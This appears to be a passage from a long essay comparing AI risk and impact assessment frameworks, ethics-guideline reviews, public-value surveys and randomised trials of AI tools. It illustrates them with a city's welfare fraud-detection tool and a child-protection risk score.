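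The two sides disagree less if risk ratings and justification serve different purposes. An estimate of likelihood and severity can show the city where a right is in danger and whether a safeguard has helped. Whether the remaining danger is permissible cannot be settled by that estimate alone, because it depends on what the city is trying to achieve and whether it has a less harmful way to do it. On this reading, the Act's weakness is that providers may take "acceptable" in Article 9 to mean "low", and that none of the six elements of Article 27 requires deployers to justify the remaining danger.

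### A compromise over principles

Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, further argues that legislators concentrated on managing risks and neglected to define principles specifically for AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add an article of general principles, close to the experts' seven requirements, that would cover all AI systems and not only high-risk ones, but the final Act left it out. Without such principles, he thinks, the Act must rely mainly on the assessment of fundamental rights, and could otherwise become a law only about safety and security. He also objects to leaving the method for assessing rights to standards bodies, which he considers unsuited to the task.

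The missing article may not have helped. Mantelero himself finds the proposed principles vague, and says they often repeat those in other laws without explaining how the two sets relate. A provider told to respect "fairness" would still have to work out what fairness requires in a particular case, which is the question Clouser and Gert put to Beauchamp and Childress. Mantelero wants more specific principles, with guidelines for applying them to AI design. An assessor could use these to explain why a risk is unacceptable, which a matrix of ratings does not show.

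Mantelero also explains why legislators might have settled for less. He sees the Act as a typical first attempt to regulate a new technology. Steam engines often exploded in the early industrial revolution. Strict liability, under which the owner pays whether or not he was careless, would have protected the injured best, but courts and legislators mostly introduced it later, when safety measures had become cheaper and easier to install. Similarly, American and European legislators first limited internet companies' liability for illegal content, and imposed stricter duties once large platforms had the means to deal with it. Light rules at the start attract investment and let more firms enter the market, and harm becomes easier to prevent as the technology matures.

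This is a plausible account of how such laws develop, but as a defence of the Act it relies on adding up effects across different people. People who live near the first steam engines suffer the explosions, while later generations get safe and cheap power. Someone who believes that rights are owed to each individual has no reason to accept that exchange just because the total is positive. Legislators seem to have accepted it for some rights and not for others. They would not let anyone scrape faces for a recognition database in return for future benefits, but they gave the city until December 2027 to write down what its fraud tool may do to the families whose rent money it stops.

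## What the NIST framework and other voluntary frameworks rest on

Many organisations assess their AI systems even though no law requires it, and voluntary frameworks exist to help them. The main one in the United States is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress called for in 2020. Because nobody has to use it, it had to be acceptable to organisations with very different aims. NIST justified its criteria in terms of harm and let each organisation decide how much harm to accept.

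### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A city that applied them to its fraud tool would name the officials responsible for it (Govern) and identify whom it affects and how it might help (Map). It would then test how often the tool flags honest households (Measure) and decide whether to fix, restrict or drop it (Manage). The city would also compare the tool with ways of finding fraud that don't use AI.

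The criteria are seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

1. valid and reliable
2. safe
3. secure and resilient
4. accountable and transparent
5. explainable and interpretable
6. privacy-enhanced
7. fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST justifies these seven characteristics by their effects, although they look like principles and most would fit under the five that Floridi and Cowls proposed. It says that making systems trustworthy can reduce risk, and warns that neglecting the characteristics can make bad consequences more likely and more serious. On this account, all seven are instrumental. NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, as the EU AI Act does.

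NIST's idea of harm is broad. It includes harm to people's rights and civil liberties as well as to their safety or income, so an assessor may count it as a harm when an official looks at a claimant's bank records, even if nothing follows from it. It also includes harm to ecosystems, a term that covers the financial system as well as the natural environment, and harm to the organisation that uses the AI, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. NIST puts risks of serious injury or death first, but otherwise it mostly lets each organisation decide which risks are highest. A city could therefore give more attention to the risk of a newspaper exposing its tool than to the risk of families losing their homes.

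The framework also covers benefits, which Fourie found missing from the EU AI Act. Under its Map function, an organisation documents the good a system might do and the harm its errors might cause, financial or otherwise. Someone who judges AI by its effects would welcome this. NIST also warns that measures of risk can be too simple, that people can game them, and that they can hide differences between groups.

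Harm explains some of the characteristics better than others. In discussing explainability, NIST assumes that people perceive a risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output. But a claimant whose rent money has stopped wants an explanation so that she can correct a mistake, not just to feel less at risk. NIST comes closer to Vredenburgh's idea of self-advocacy when it describes transparency as often necessary for correcting wrong decisions.

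### Each organisation sets its own threshold

An assessor who knows that harm is the reason for a criterion still needs to know how much harm to accept. NIST explicitly does not prescribe a "risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. It says organisations should follow any limits set by law or by the norms of their sector, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

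Suppose two cities buy the same fraud tool, and in each city it stops payments to 400 honest households a month. One city has decided to tolerate 100 such mistakes a month and the other 500. The first must improve the tool or give it up, while the second can record the remaining risk as within its tolerance, even though the households are equally badly off in both cities.

An organization's risk tolerance also affects whom it consults. NIST recommends consulting affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a city that tolerates more risk can justify consulting fewer of the people who could be harmed.

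NIST defines risk tolerance as the organisation's readiness to bear risk, even though it recognises that the risk left over after safeguards falls directly on users and other affected people. This definition works well for an investor who gambles with her own savings, but not for a city whose decisions could leave residents behind with the rent. Hansson distinguishes between the people who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. NIST's definition omits this distinction, although this is where it matters most.

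NIST has a reasonable defence for setting so few limits on risk. The framework covers every sector, and an error rate that would be trivial in a music app could be disastrous in surgery. NIST also has no power to set binding limits, and a voluntary framework with strict ones might attract few users. Its one outer limit is that organisations should stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or a catastrophe is possible, until they can manage the risk. However, the organisation itself usually judges whether a harm is severe.

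The framework's appeal to harm helps an assessor identify what to look for, but the verdict depends on the organisation's aims and the law that applies to it. This leaves a procedural duty to choose the threshold, write it down and be ready to defend it. NIST treats conflicts between the characteristics in the same way. Measurement can show how much privacy would be lost for a gain in accuracy, but the choice depends on values, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it. This resembles accountability in Bovens's sense, except that the framework provides no forum with the power to question the organisation or impose consequences.

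Lawmakers can attach legal consequences to a voluntary framework. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out that Colorado's original AI Act recognised the NIST framework as a basis for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Under a law like the original, a threshold that a company chose for itself could help it answer a complaint from someone who never agreed to it.

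### How politics reached the list

A voluntary framework is also easier to change than a treaty or a statute. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), a web version of the framework's opening pages, now has a notice citing this instruction and announcing a revision.

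The instruction fits the text of version 1.0 only loosely. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noticed that the framework does not mention misinformation, which NIST discusses in its separate 2024 guidance on generative AI. The closest match for diversity is part of the Govern function, which gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The closest match for climate is a recommendation to assess the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. None of the three subjects is one of the seven characteristics, so NIST could carry out the instruction literally and keep the whole list, although the framework's passage on fairness mentions "equity".

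The White House's reasons for the deletions show that it was replacing some values with others. NIST recommended diverse teams because they bring more points of view and so find more problems, a claim that evidence could show to be false. The White House did not offer such evidence. It argued that AI should protect free speech, and that the systems the government buys should reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas".

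If organisations stop assessing the environmental impact of their systems, they will not weigh that impact in their decisions, however large it is. Metcalf and colleagues argued that in any impact assessment, choosing which harms to count is already part of the judgement. A supporter of the plan could fairly reply that NIST had put contested political values into a technical guide, and that removing them makes it more neutral, but removing them is also a choice about which harms to count.

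On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which seems to be NIST's new label for AI in general, since its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) covers NIST's ordinary work on testing, guidelines and standards. The illustration with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

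### Three frameworks with other grounds

The four functions can also rest on a different foundation, such as international human rights. NIST (2025) pointed to a US State Department guide that applies the framework to those rights. An organisation using the guide would still map, measure and manage, but it would look for ways its system might fail to respect people's rights.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, started from rights when it developed HUDERIA, a method for assessing how a system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) supplies questions for the first stage, in which an assessor looks for features of the system and its setting that affect the scope, scale, probability and reversibility of harm. A city assessing a fraud-detection tool, for example, would ask whether another approach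 could find fraud with less risk to people's rights, and whether past discrimination had shaped the tool's training data.

One of these questions concerns how many people a system affects. The examples range from a local charity's chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, whose reach the Council of Europe calls small, to a digital identity system that controls access to welfare for more than 50 million people. Bad advice from the chatbot about a shelter could still lead to a survivor's death, so an assessor who looked only at numbers would badly underestimate the danger. HUDERIA avoids this by treating scale as one factor among several.

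Human rights treaties are a firmer basis than an organisation's own tolerance for risk, because a city cannot change them to suit its tool. But the Council of Europe describes HUDERIA itself as non-binding, and its questions as neither best practice nor a minimum standard. A city could skip half the questions without breaking any HUDERIA rule, although it might still violate the rights they are meant to protect.

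UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, published in 2023, is mainly for public officials who buy AI systems. It puts into practice the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful and just societies. Its principles follow from these values. An official using the tool first considers whether AI is a proportionate way to achieve the aim, then checks the system against each principle.

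UNESCO treats a flourishing environment as a value alongside human rights, whereas the Council of Europe includes environmental damage because it may affect people's enjoyment of their rights. The Council of Europe gives the example of a system that reprocesses the same 100 terabytes of data every night without producing anything new. If the system ran entirely on clean electricity and nobody was worse off, an assessor following HUDERIA would have little reason to object.

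ISO/IEC 42005 elaborates on the assessment of impacts on individuals, groups and society in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI under which outside auditors can certify an organisation. Dhiman explains that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. The assessment therefore examines effects on people but doesn't set limits on them, so a company that cares about human rights and one that cares only about avoiding lawsuits could both follow it well.

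### Privacy in four frameworks

All four frameworks include privacy. Their reasons differ, but they would lead to much the same advice for the city's fraud tool, which is to collect fewer records, keep them secure and limit who can see them.

| Framework | Why privacy matters | What would allow the city to use the records |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | It protects autonomy, identity and dignity | The remaining risk is within the city's tolerance |
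| HUDERIA | It is a human right | The city has a justification that human rights law accepts |
| UNESCO | It is a right essential to dignity, autonomy and agency | The use is proportionate and is not mass surveillance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Its loss is one kind of harm to people | The responsible managers approve the assessed impact |

NIST's definition of privacy includes freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's power to consent to the disclosure of facts about themselves. Someone who holds either the constitutive or the independent view could accept it. The definition suggests that people have a claim to privacy, but the Measure function treats privacy as a risk to examine and document, and NIST expects organisations to balance the amount of privacy against the other characteristics. NIST notes that techniques for protecting privacy can make a system less accurate when data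 are scarce, which may affect fairness.

NIST's guidance covers both leaks and AI's ability to infer private facts that nobody disclosed, as when the supermarket's software worked out that a customer was pregnant. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that NIST has also updated its separate Privacy Framework to help organisations manage the privacy risks of AI and automated decisions.

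The frameworks treat the case differently if the records can never leak and the claimants never find out that officials read them. A city using ISO/IEC 42005 might record almost no impact. A city using NIST's framework could do the same by setting a high risk tolerance, although it would have to ignore much of NIST's own definition of privacy. Under HUDERIA, the city would still have to consider whether it had interfered with the claimants' right to private life. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a public authority to interfere with that right only if the law permits it and it is necessary in a democratic society for one of the aims the article lists, which do not include the city's willingness to take a risk.

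An official using UNESCO's tool would face a similar question for a different reason. The Recommendation rules out using AI for mass surveillance, so she would have to decide whether comparing the bank records, water use and past addresses of 20,000 households counts as mass surveillance. She would have no UNESCO court rulings to guide her, whereas HUDERIA's users can draw on decades of rulings about private life.

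### Whether the frameworks can be merged

Organisations that work in several countries would like to do a single assessment. Dhiman tries to merge the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. The resulting taxonomy sorts their requirements into eight domains: accountability, risk and impact assessment, data, transparency and records, human oversight, robustness and security, monitoring, and suppliers. It also compares the three instruments on five layers, from their purpose down to the evidence they require.

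Much of this works. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers could test for bias once and file the result with links to the NIST function, the ISO clause and the AI Act article it serves. An auditor and a regulator could then both use it. Dhiman expects this to save organisations from repeating work, which is plausible, but no field study has yet measured the saving.

Dhiman also identifies differences that no table can remove. The AI Act is binding, the NIST framework is voluntary, and an ISO certificate shows only that an organisation runs a proper management system. The AI Act usually classes a system as high-risk because its use appears on a list, while NIST's users measure risk in context. The fraud tool could therefore be high-risk in law and low-risk by the city's own measurements. Dhiman proposes recording each result separately, so that a favourable internal result never overrides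 a legal duty.

The taxonomy has no separate domain for privacy or fairness. Dhiman shows how the taxonomy can still address fairness, by tracing protection against discrimination from a principle to a company policy, then to a test for bias, a legal duty and a document. The city could trace privacy in the same way, but it could also complete all eight domains, with accurate data and excellent records, without deciding whether it was entitled to read the bank statements. The taxonomy's purpose layer lists responsible management, trustworthy AI and the protection of fundamental rights, with no rule for cases where they conflict.

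This is more a limit of the taxonomy than a mistake in it. Dhiman concludes that one of the three instruments covers how an organisation should govern AI, another how it should manage risk, and the third what the law requires. The human rights obligations are outside all three. In Dhiman's view, they come from instruments such as the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and the operational frameworks assume these obligations but do not create them.

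The Council of Europe also says that other assessments and certificates "do not replace or merge with" HUDERIA, though an assessor may use them as supporting evidence. A test showing that the fraud tool's data are secure would be useful evidence about one risk to private life, but it could not justify the city's decision to look at the data.

A city could still keep one file for all the frameworks it uses, but it would have to decide what to do when its own risk tolerance allows a use of bank records that respect for private life would forbid. In a country bound by the European Convention, the law settles this. Where no such law applies, the city has to choose whether to treat privacy as a right or as a risk.

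## Reviews of measures and surveys of public priorities

When no law specifies whether a city should treat privacy as a right or as a risk, officials may look at what other people have decided. Researchers have counted the principles in ethics guidelines, collected the measures that computer scientists use, and asked the public which values they put first. These studies show which criteria have wide support, but they show less about what grounds those criteria, because people can support the same criterion for different reasons and few of the researchers asked why.

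### The same words in 84 guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 AI guidelines, nearly nine in ten of them published after 2016. American and British organisations issued 34 of the 84, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sorted the contents of 36 prominent statements of AI principles into eight themes, including privacy, accountability, safety, transparency and fairness.

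Jobin and colleagues grouped the guidelines' contents under 11 principles. Transparency appears in 73 guidelines, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only these five appear in more than half of the guidelines, and none of the 11 appears in all of them. Dignity appears in 13 and solidarity in six.

The reasons given for these principles vary. Most writers who justify transparency present it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but others want it for legal reasons or to build trust, and a few connect it with democracy. Some guidelines treat privacy as a value to uphold and others as a right to protect, often without defining it. A city could adopt all of these guidelines and still not know whether paying claimants three weeks earlier makes up for reading their bank records. "Harm" has no settled meaning either. In the guidelines it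 mostly means discrimination, violations of privacy or physical injury, so a company that promises to avoid harm may be promising fairness and privacy.

The counts are also a poor guide to importance. Transparency is counted twelve times as often as solidarity, which doesn't show that it matters twelve times as much. Jobin and colleagues suggest that transparency may lead the list partly because it helps or hinders many other values, as Turilli and Floridi had argued. People with different ultimate goals can therefore all have a use for it.

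The guidelines rest on different grounds, which principlism allows, since it holds that rival theories can share principles. But they also differ over what the principles mean, whom they bind and how to carry them out, which leaves less agreement than principlism needs. For example, some writers hold developers responsible for what AI does, while others hold institutions or a whole industry responsible.

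Stahl and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 38 impact assessment methods they reviewed, with some convergence but no full agreement on content, structure or implementation. The methods ranged from short blog posts to elaborate spreadsheets of scoring criteria, and a simple count weights them all equally. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno note that some methods look for bias in algorithms, some for privacy risks and some for ethical problems in general, and that some require publication while others serve internal compliance.

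Skoric and colleagues respond with a list of questions for judging an assessment method, including whether it allows an organisation to abandon a system that is too harmful and whether it takes its benchmarks from international human rights law. They had to argue for human rights as a foundation, because they could not have derived one by counting what existing methods contain.

### What 791 measures measure

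*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 computing papers for testing whether AI systems follow the 11 principles. It then uses ideas from safety engineering to examine how each measure relates to harm.

In their scheme, an attribute is a property of a system that somebody can observe. A hazard is a condition in which one or more attributes have moved outside the expected range, so that harm becomes possible. A harm is a bad experience that somebody has because people are using the system. The city's fraud tool can illustrate the whole chain:

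| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | The monthly list of flagged claims |
| Attribute | How the flags fall across districts |
| Measure | The share of honest claimants flagged in each district |
| Threshold | The largest gap between districts that the city will tolerate |
| Hazard | Honest northern claimants get far more flags than southern ones |
| Harm | A northern family goes without its rent money and loses its home |

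The measure tells the city about the hazard. To learn about the harm, somebody has to find out what happened to the families.

Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles share 79 measures. Most measures test the model (57.3%) or its output (42.6%), and some test both. Only a quarter examine how people interact with the output. Very few cover the whole system, and most of those concern energy use and emissions.

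Principles that appear in more guidelines do not necessarily have more measures. Responsibility and non-maleficence each appear in 60 of the 84 guidelines but are among the seven principles with few measures. Trust appears in only 28 guidelines and has 84 measures. Ease of measurement probably explains part of this. A researcher can calculate error rates from a dataset, or ask users on a questionnaire how far they trust a system. Accountability is harder to measure, because testing the model cannot show whether any forum has the power to question the city. The shortage of safety measures may partly reflect the search, which looked for papers about ethical principles, because engineers who test whether a system is safe often don't describe their work in those terms.

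Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. One measure in the collection, the HONEST score, gives the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It describes the text but not its effect on readers. Only a few papers, all on energy and emissions, discussed using their measures for long-term monitoring. Among harms to society as a whole, the measures cover only environmental damage and the loss of information, for instance when users cannot understand a system. None of the 791 measures covers political, cultural or economic harm, so none would show whether face recognition was keeping people away from protests.

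Only 26.9% of the measures come with an explicit standard for interpreting the result, and few papers discuss where the threshold should lie. A common rule of thumb is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Suppose the fraud tool wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in the north and 1% in the south. If the city compares the shares of honest claimants who are not flagged, the rates are 98% and 99%, and the tool passes easily. If it compares the shares who are flagged, the southern rate is half the northern one, and the tool looks very unequal. The rule doesn't specify which rates to compare, though a view about what makes the gap unfair might settle that choice.

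These failings are serious for someone who judges AI by its effects, but they matter less to someone who thinks a city owes its residents equal treatment. On that view, the uneven flags may themselves be the wrong, whatever happens to the families afterwards. Rismani and colleagues' scheme has no place for this view because it defines harm as an experience. Under that definition, a claimant is not harmed when an official reads her records without her knowledge. The number of records officials open would then count only as a sign of danger, although on the independent view of privacy it would come close to measuring the wrong directly.

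The collection has other limits. The main search covered papers from January 2017 to August 2023, and the analysis concentrated on systems built for one application, so it leaves out most tests for today's chatbots and agents. Rismani and colleagues also used their own judgement to match measures with harms. And a measure may appear in a published paper without any company using it.

### What people put first

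Surveys can show whether the public shares the priorities of the people who write guidelines and design measures. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. The analysis covers the 516, 607 and 140 people, respectively, who passed attention checks.

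Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values. If they had picked at random, each value would have appeared in about 42% of the lists. In the public sample, 76% of people chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most of the values as less important than the public did. However, 156 of the 175 practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of their profession.

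Jakesch and colleagues estimate that differences in political views account for about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public over fairness. About 52% of the practitioners and 26% of the public sample called themselves liberal. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance. A city therefore has to ask the people most exposed to unfair treatment what their priorities are, rather than assume it knows.

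The survey also made participants choose between values. Most put privacy above fairness when told that treating everyone equally might require collecting more sensitive data. The city has the same problem when it checks whether its tool flags ethnic minorities too often. But the survey question didn't mention asking for volunteers or deleting the data after the test, options that might have changed many answers. Across the three samples, people tended to prefer fairness over performance for a bank's loan decisions, but performance over fairness for diagnosing disease.

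*From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of AI practitioners, criticises the survey for recording what people chose without their reasons. The results would not distinguish someone who chose privacy because she fears identity theft from someone who chose it because she thinks her bank has no right to the information.

In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) asked German internet users to rate designs for an AI system that looks for tax fraud, much like the city's system. Each person rated eight designs from 1 to 7, with a tick or a cross shown against each of seven properties. The researchers then used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each property added to a person's ratings. This method prevents people from calling every property very important.

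On average, accountability added 0.8 of a point. Fairness, privacy and security added 0.66 each, accuracy 0.64 and explainability 0.57. The seventh property, the absence of human supervision, added 0.32, so the average respondent slightly preferred systems that people don't supervise. Kieslich and colleagues think respondents may have expected a machine to be less biased than an official.

Respondents differed widely around these averages. About 14% of the 1,099 respondents cared mainly about keeping a human in control, and strongly disliked the property that respondents favoured on average. For another 24%, the properties hardly affected their ratings. Before the analysis, the researchers removed 104 people who gave all eight designs the same rating. Counting these people as indifferent would have raised the indifferent share to about 31%.

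The largest group, also 31%, wanted every principle satisfied. Its members gave one design an average of 6.3 and none of the others more than 2.3. This suggests that many of them, like Mantelero, may have refused to let a strength in one property make up for a weakness in another. The statistical model allows this because it adds up the value of each property, as Canada's questionnaire adds up points. They may also just have found it easy to favour the design with the most ticks.

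In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 members of online panels in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of AI systems. Each person imagined being a patient, a loan applicant or a student, and made 11 choices. Every system came with four of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had identified. Privacy ranked first, followed by fairness and transparency, while sustainability and solidarity ranked last.

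The differences were small. Privacy ranked highest and solidarity lowest, but the model's coefficients imply that about 56% of people would choose a system offering privacy over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity. About 52% would choose privacy over transparency. The ranking also changed with the setting. Fairness came first for loans, and avoiding harm was much more important in medicine.

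Carroll and colleagues classed 47% of participants as "ethically disengaged", because responsibility was the only principle that noticeably affected their choices. They suggest that these participants may trust institutions to supervise AI, and conclude that regulation might suit this group. But people who were bored and clicked almost at random would produce much the same data, so that explanation is also possible. Chinese participants were especially likely to be in this group, so it is hard to tell whether they care less about privacy, as the results suggest, or just answered less consistently.

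### Why the surveys have different winners

| Survey | Respondents | Task | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 516 people matched to the US census | Pick five of 12 values | Safety |
| Kieslich and colleagues | 1,099 German internet users | Rate eight designs for a tax fraud system | Accountability |
| Carroll and colleagues | 829 panel members in four countries | Choose between pairs of systems | Privacy |

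Differences between countries and years may explain some of this, but so may the wording. The American survey described a safe system as one that works reliably and whose developers guard against physical, emotional and psychological harm, which covers much of what an effect-based assessor cares about. The German survey had no equivalent. Its nearest property was up-to-date protection against hackers. It described accountability as the tax authority taking full responsibility for any damage from false accusations, which sounds like a promise of compensation. A person who wanted protection from harm could reasonably have chosen safety in one survey and accountability in the other.

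People also answered in different roles. Carroll and colleagues asked which system a person would prefer for her own treatment, loan or education. Solidarity and sustainability unsurprisingly did badly, since they mostly benefit other people. Carroll and colleagues advise developers that they can give these principles lower priority. This may be sound commercial advice, but a patient who ignores energy use when choosing a system to diagnose her may still want the law to limit that energy use.

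### How far people disagree about harm

People disagree even about how harmful something is, so an assessor may not avoid these problems by asking only about harm. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One example asked which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. The person asking might be a researcher who needs the information or someone in danger.

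Li and colleagues chose the requests partly to provoke disagreement, so the results can't show how common disagreement is, but they do give some idea of its sources. The content of a request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits alone explained about 2%, although the design limited how much traits could explain. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

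The raters reacted most strongly to immediate and tangible dangers, such as harm to children, and less to psychological and social harm. A city that used ratings like these to judge how serious its tool's effects were would probably underestimate slow damage, such as a loss of trust between neighbours. Requests that touched on basic rights or duties of fairness also tended to get higher ratings. This is weak evidence because a language model labelled these features, but it suggests that people asked about harm may include wrongs that an effect-based assessor would list separately or not at all.

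### What public opinion can ground

Jakesch and colleagues found that their respondents put safety first, but they warn against concluding from this that safety ought to come before autonomy. In the city's case, suppose 90% of residents would accept a tool that adds points for foreign names if it caught more fraud. The people with foreign names would still have the same complaint. On the will theory of rights, each of them has a claim to equal treatment that only she can waive, however many of her neighbours accept the tool.

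Preferences matter more directly on the desire account of a good life, but the assessor then needs to know what the claimants themselves want, and how strongly. A national average would mostly reflect the views of people whose records nobody will read.

Public opinion can carry more weight when several options are permissible and someone must choose one. The city cannot equalise both its error rates and the reliability of its flags across districts, and people who care about fairness may reasonably prefer either. Residents have a better claim than the vendor to make that choice. If the council follows their preference, those who disagree can at least see that the vendor, which has a commercial interest, did not make the decision. This makes the ranking more legitimate, although the majority may still have chosen the worse option.

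A survey gives only part of that legitimacy. The crowdworkers who answered Jakesch and colleagues' questions took a median of eight minutes. They did not hear one another's arguments, would not live with the result, and could not vote anyone out of office over it. A council that held public meetings, let claimants speak and then voted would make a more legitimate decision, even if it reached the same answer.

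Jakesch and colleagues suggest that guidelines could require practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a preference their survey found to be widely held. Since most respondents put privacy above performance, a vendor that wanted the fraud tool to use more bank records for a small gain in accuracy would have to explain why. It might have a good reason, such as sparing hundreds of honest families a wrongful stop. The council would have to judge that reason on evidence about those families and on what it owes the people whose records it reads.

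## Trials that measure what AI does to people

A council that wants to know whether a tool helps or harms families can run a randomised trial. A lottery decides which people, classes or offices get the AI system and which carry on as before, and researchers later compare the two groups. This is the most direct form of effect-based assessment, because the group without the system shows roughly what would have happened anyway. The researchers need an outcome to measure, preferably chosen in advance, and enough time for effects to appear.

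Even a large study can mislead if it doesn't assign people to groups by lottery. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths website that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But keen pupils may both practise more and do better in tests, so nobody can tell how much of the gap Goblins caused. A lottery would have put about as many keen pupils in each group.

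### An algorithm for child-protection workers

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a Colorado county where social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five people meet on weekday mornings, discuss each report and look up the family's history. They choose about 30% of reports for investigation. A wrong decision may leave a child with someone who is hurting her, or send an investigator to question a family that has done nothing wrong.

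The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That likelihood is below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The developers trained the tool on about 500,000 older records and left out race, ethnicity and disability. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection, and the tool doesn't use the current allegation. Workers could overrule the score, and sometimes had to, because state law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse.

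From November 2020 to March 2022, a lottery assigned each reported household to one of two groups, covering 4,681 children in total. Teams could see scores only for families in the first group, and a family stayed in its group if it was reported again. Teams looked at the score in at least 73% of first-group cases, but Grimon and Mills compared everyone in the first group with everyone in the second. Counting only the cases where teams looked would have led to the Goblins problem again, since teams might have skipped the score for certain kinds of family.

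An agency's own records are a poor measure of harm because they partly reflect who reports families and whom the agency investigates. Grimon and Mills therefore used statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and drug-related visits, and weighted them equally in a "harm index".

| Outcome | Without the tool | Estimated change with the tool | *p* |
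|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 1,000 children | 166 | 34 fewer (21%) | 0.068 |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.05 lower | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | 0.9 percentage points fewer | 0.004 |
| Admissions with a maltreatment diagnosis per 1,000 children | 12 | 2 fewer | 0.585 |

The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. The fall in injuries is the most striking result, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. The index gives somewhat firmer evidence. Grimon and Mills had registered its six parts in advance, but not the way of combining them or the use of the worst 1% as an outcome. Other ways of combining the parts gave similar results. They checked whether frightened parents might have stopped taking children to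 hospital, and found no significant change in how often children went.

When the teams could see the scores, they did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have become better at recognising which families they could safely leave alone, since the children in those families later had fewer of the worrying hospital visits. This may be because the score already summed up the family's past and, according to their notes, the teams more often discussed who had custody and what had changed recently.

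Opponents of such tools fear that software trained on old decisions will repeat old discrimination. Without the scores, the teams investigated low-risk Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-risk children. With the scores, the rates were similar. This evidence is encouraging but fragile because the trial included only about 170 Black children. The gaps in hospital harm also narrowed by 50% to 80% for Black, Hispanic and poor children and for girls, but these changes could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills reported them as highly significant in earlier versions of the paper because of a software error, which they have since corrected. They also estimate that an agency that simply followed the scores would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did on their own.

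The tool's developer co-leads the research programme that includes the trial, which is a reason to want independent trials, although the hospital records came from an outside body. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and the county later received fewer reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. In Colorado, by contrast, Grimon and Mills detected no change in foster placements or repeat reports, although their trial was too small to rule out sizeable changes in placements.

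### Objections that fewer injuries do not answer

In 2023 researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group criticised a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for reasons that don't depend on whether it reduces injuries. They objected that it could count a parent's old contact with public services against the family indefinitely, and that families had no real way to challenge their scores.

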